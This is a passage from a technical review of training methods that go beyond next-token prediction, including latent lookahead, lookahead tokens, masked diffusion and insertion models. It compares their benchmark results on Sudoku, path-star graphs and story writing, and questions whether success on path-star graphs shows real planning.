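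With 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, this method solved 11.3% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt. Next-latent prediction solved 10.6%, multi-token prediction 9.2% and next-token training 8.8%. The improvement over next-latent prediction is about one of the benchmark's 164 problems, so it is weak evidence that the second level helps. The method did predict more accurately at long range, and when its drafts were used to speed up code generation, slightly more tokens were accepted per step (3.41 instead of 3.26).

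### Looking ahead during generation

The methods so far add computation mainly during training. *Thinking into the Future* describes latent lookahead, which also adds computation when the model writes an answer. Before choosing a token, the model feeds its final vector back in as another input and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. Training matches the resulting vectors to the next several correct tokens. These vectors can attend to each other in both directions, so information about a later token can change the model's choice of the first.

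Sudoku shows why changing the order of prediction might help. One cell might allow either 1 or 3, while another cell in the same row allows only 3. Filling in the 3 first leaves 1 as the only option for the other cell.

The researchers trained two-layer transformers on Sudoku, mazes, and ProsQA, in which the model must determine which of two nodes is reachable from a starting node. A second baseline inserted blank "pause" tokens before the answer, which gave the model extra computation without requiring a prediction at each step. Accuracy is in percent.

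| Training | 4×4 Sudoku | 9×9 Sudoku | ProsQA | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 78.0 | 12.5 | 80.5 | 18.5 |
| Pause tokens | 86.0 | 12.5 | 82.5 | 19.5 |
| Latent lookahead | 93.5 | 35.5 | 91.8 | 21.5 |

The maze results differ by only about six mazes in a test set of 200. The Sudoku gains are more convincing, and depth alone does not explain them, since an ordinary 32-layer transformer reached only 80% on the small puzzles. Multi-token prediction also improved Sudoku accuracy but stopped benefiting from longer horizons sooner than latent lookahead did. Adding lookahead to pretrained language models by fine-tuning gave mixed results on mathematics and logic, about level with ordinary training, and the models seemed to have trouble learning to look ahead at all.

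### Putting part of the future into the text

Another approach rearranges the training data and keeps the architecture. Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, copy a later part of a sequence to an earlier point and put it between two special markers. The answer s, a, b, c, g might become s, [b, c], a, b, c, g, where the brackets stand for the markers. Half the training sequences stay unchanged. The loss is the ordinary next-token loss, except that the model doesn't have to predict where an opening marker will appear.

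The copied nodes never include a or g. If the copy begins with c, the model has to look back one step from the goal to find it, and if it begins with b, two steps. The model therefore trains on shorter searches while still using teacher forcing. The copy also places intermediate results before the first node, where the model can read them while it generates the rest of the arm.

Thankaraj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a language model with 1 billion parameters, on 200,000 graphs. The table gives accuracy in percent when the copied section varied between examples. Each shape is written as the number of arms followed by the number of nodes after the start.

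| Training and generation | 2 × 4 | 5 × 4 | 20 × 4 | 2 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 50 | 20 | 5 | 50 |
| Lookahead tokens, answer written directly | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Lookahead tokens, subgoal written first | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91 |

On short arms, the model no longer needed to write the subgoal. It had apparently learned to do the search internally, perhaps by reusing a computation learned for the copied nodes. On longer arms, it had to write out part of the path first. A 3-billion-parameter version solved all four shapes directly after lookahead training. With plain next-token training, the same model solved the first two shapes but stayed at chance on the others, so scale helped somewhat but did not remove the failure.

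The method also helped on a harder algorithmic task, finding groups of nodes in a graph that can all reach one another. On graphs with 15 nodes, accuracy was 27% with next-token training. With the method, it was 48% when the model answered directly and 51% when it wrote its own lookahead tokens first.

### Filling in an answer in any order

Masked diffusion models do not predict tokens in a fixed left-to-right order. During training, they predict randomly hidden tokens in an answer from the tokens that remain. During generation, they start with every position blank and fill in some positions at a time, often those where their predictions are most confident.

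On a path-star graph, this training includes searches of many lengths. If a and b are hidden but c is visible, one backward lookup finds b. If the whole arm is hidden, the task is the same as in teacherless training. The model can also write the goal first, then c, b and a, so each step takes one lookup. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* attributes diffusion's success to this difference between working forward and backward. A diffusion model may solve the task without learning the long internal search that a left-to-right model needs.

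A flexible order isn't enough by itself. Fill-in-the-middle training moves a middle section of the text to the end, so the model sees both the beginning and the ending before it writes the middle. Hu and colleagues found that a model trained this way did no better than chance on star graphs. It still wrote the middle section from left to right, and they suspect it kept using the shortcut.

The task should also be harder for diffusion models when the arms vary in length. A masked model has to place each node in a numbered slot. If the arm might have three or six nodes after the start, the model can determine that c comes just before the goal, but not which slot the goal belongs in. To find the slot, it has to trace the whole arm, which is the long computation that the backward order was supposed to avoid. By contrast, mixed lengths made the task easier for left-to-right models.

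Insertion models avoid this problem because they can add a token between any two tokens already written. Starting from s and g, such a model can insert c next to g, then b next to c, without knowing how many more nodes it will need to insert. Each insertion needs only local information.

### Is success on path-star graphs evidence of planning?

These methods suggest several ways to solve the path-star task, but their results on other tasks give reason to doubt that solving it shows a general ability to plan. The clearest case is predicting a bag of words, which solved both graph shapes perfectly. With a window of 100 tokens, however, it lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on ARC-Easy by more than five points compared with next-token training. The unordered list of nodes was an ideal target in the graphs because the model could work out every node on it from the question, which is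 rarely possible for the words in ordinary text.

The ranking of methods also changes between tasks. In Ahn and colleagues' experiments, parallel heads failed on two star-graph shapes that the belief state transformer can solve. On Countdown, parallel heads did better than the belief state transformer at the longer horizons.

Stories test Bachmann and Nagarajan's original concern more directly, and the results are discouraging. Thankaraj and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare children's stories written without a specified goal. GPT-4 preferred the model trained with lookahead tokens only 40% of the time, significantly less than half, mostly because of how the stories ended. When the researchers gave that model a future sentence as a goal, GPT-4 preferred its stories to those of a baseline prompted with examples 77% of the time. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred the belief state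 transformer to fill-in-the-middle training in 64% of comparisons when both had to reach a given ending. Writing towards a given ending is useful, but these last two comparisons don't test whether a model can choose an ending itself.

The path-star task is useful as a diagnostic, since most of the methods designed to solve it also improved performance on Countdown. But Frydenlund's objection still applies, because a model can pass by learning to reconstruct one arm from shuffled edges. Unlike most planning problems, the task doesn't require the model to compare several possible goals or revise its plan when circumstances change.
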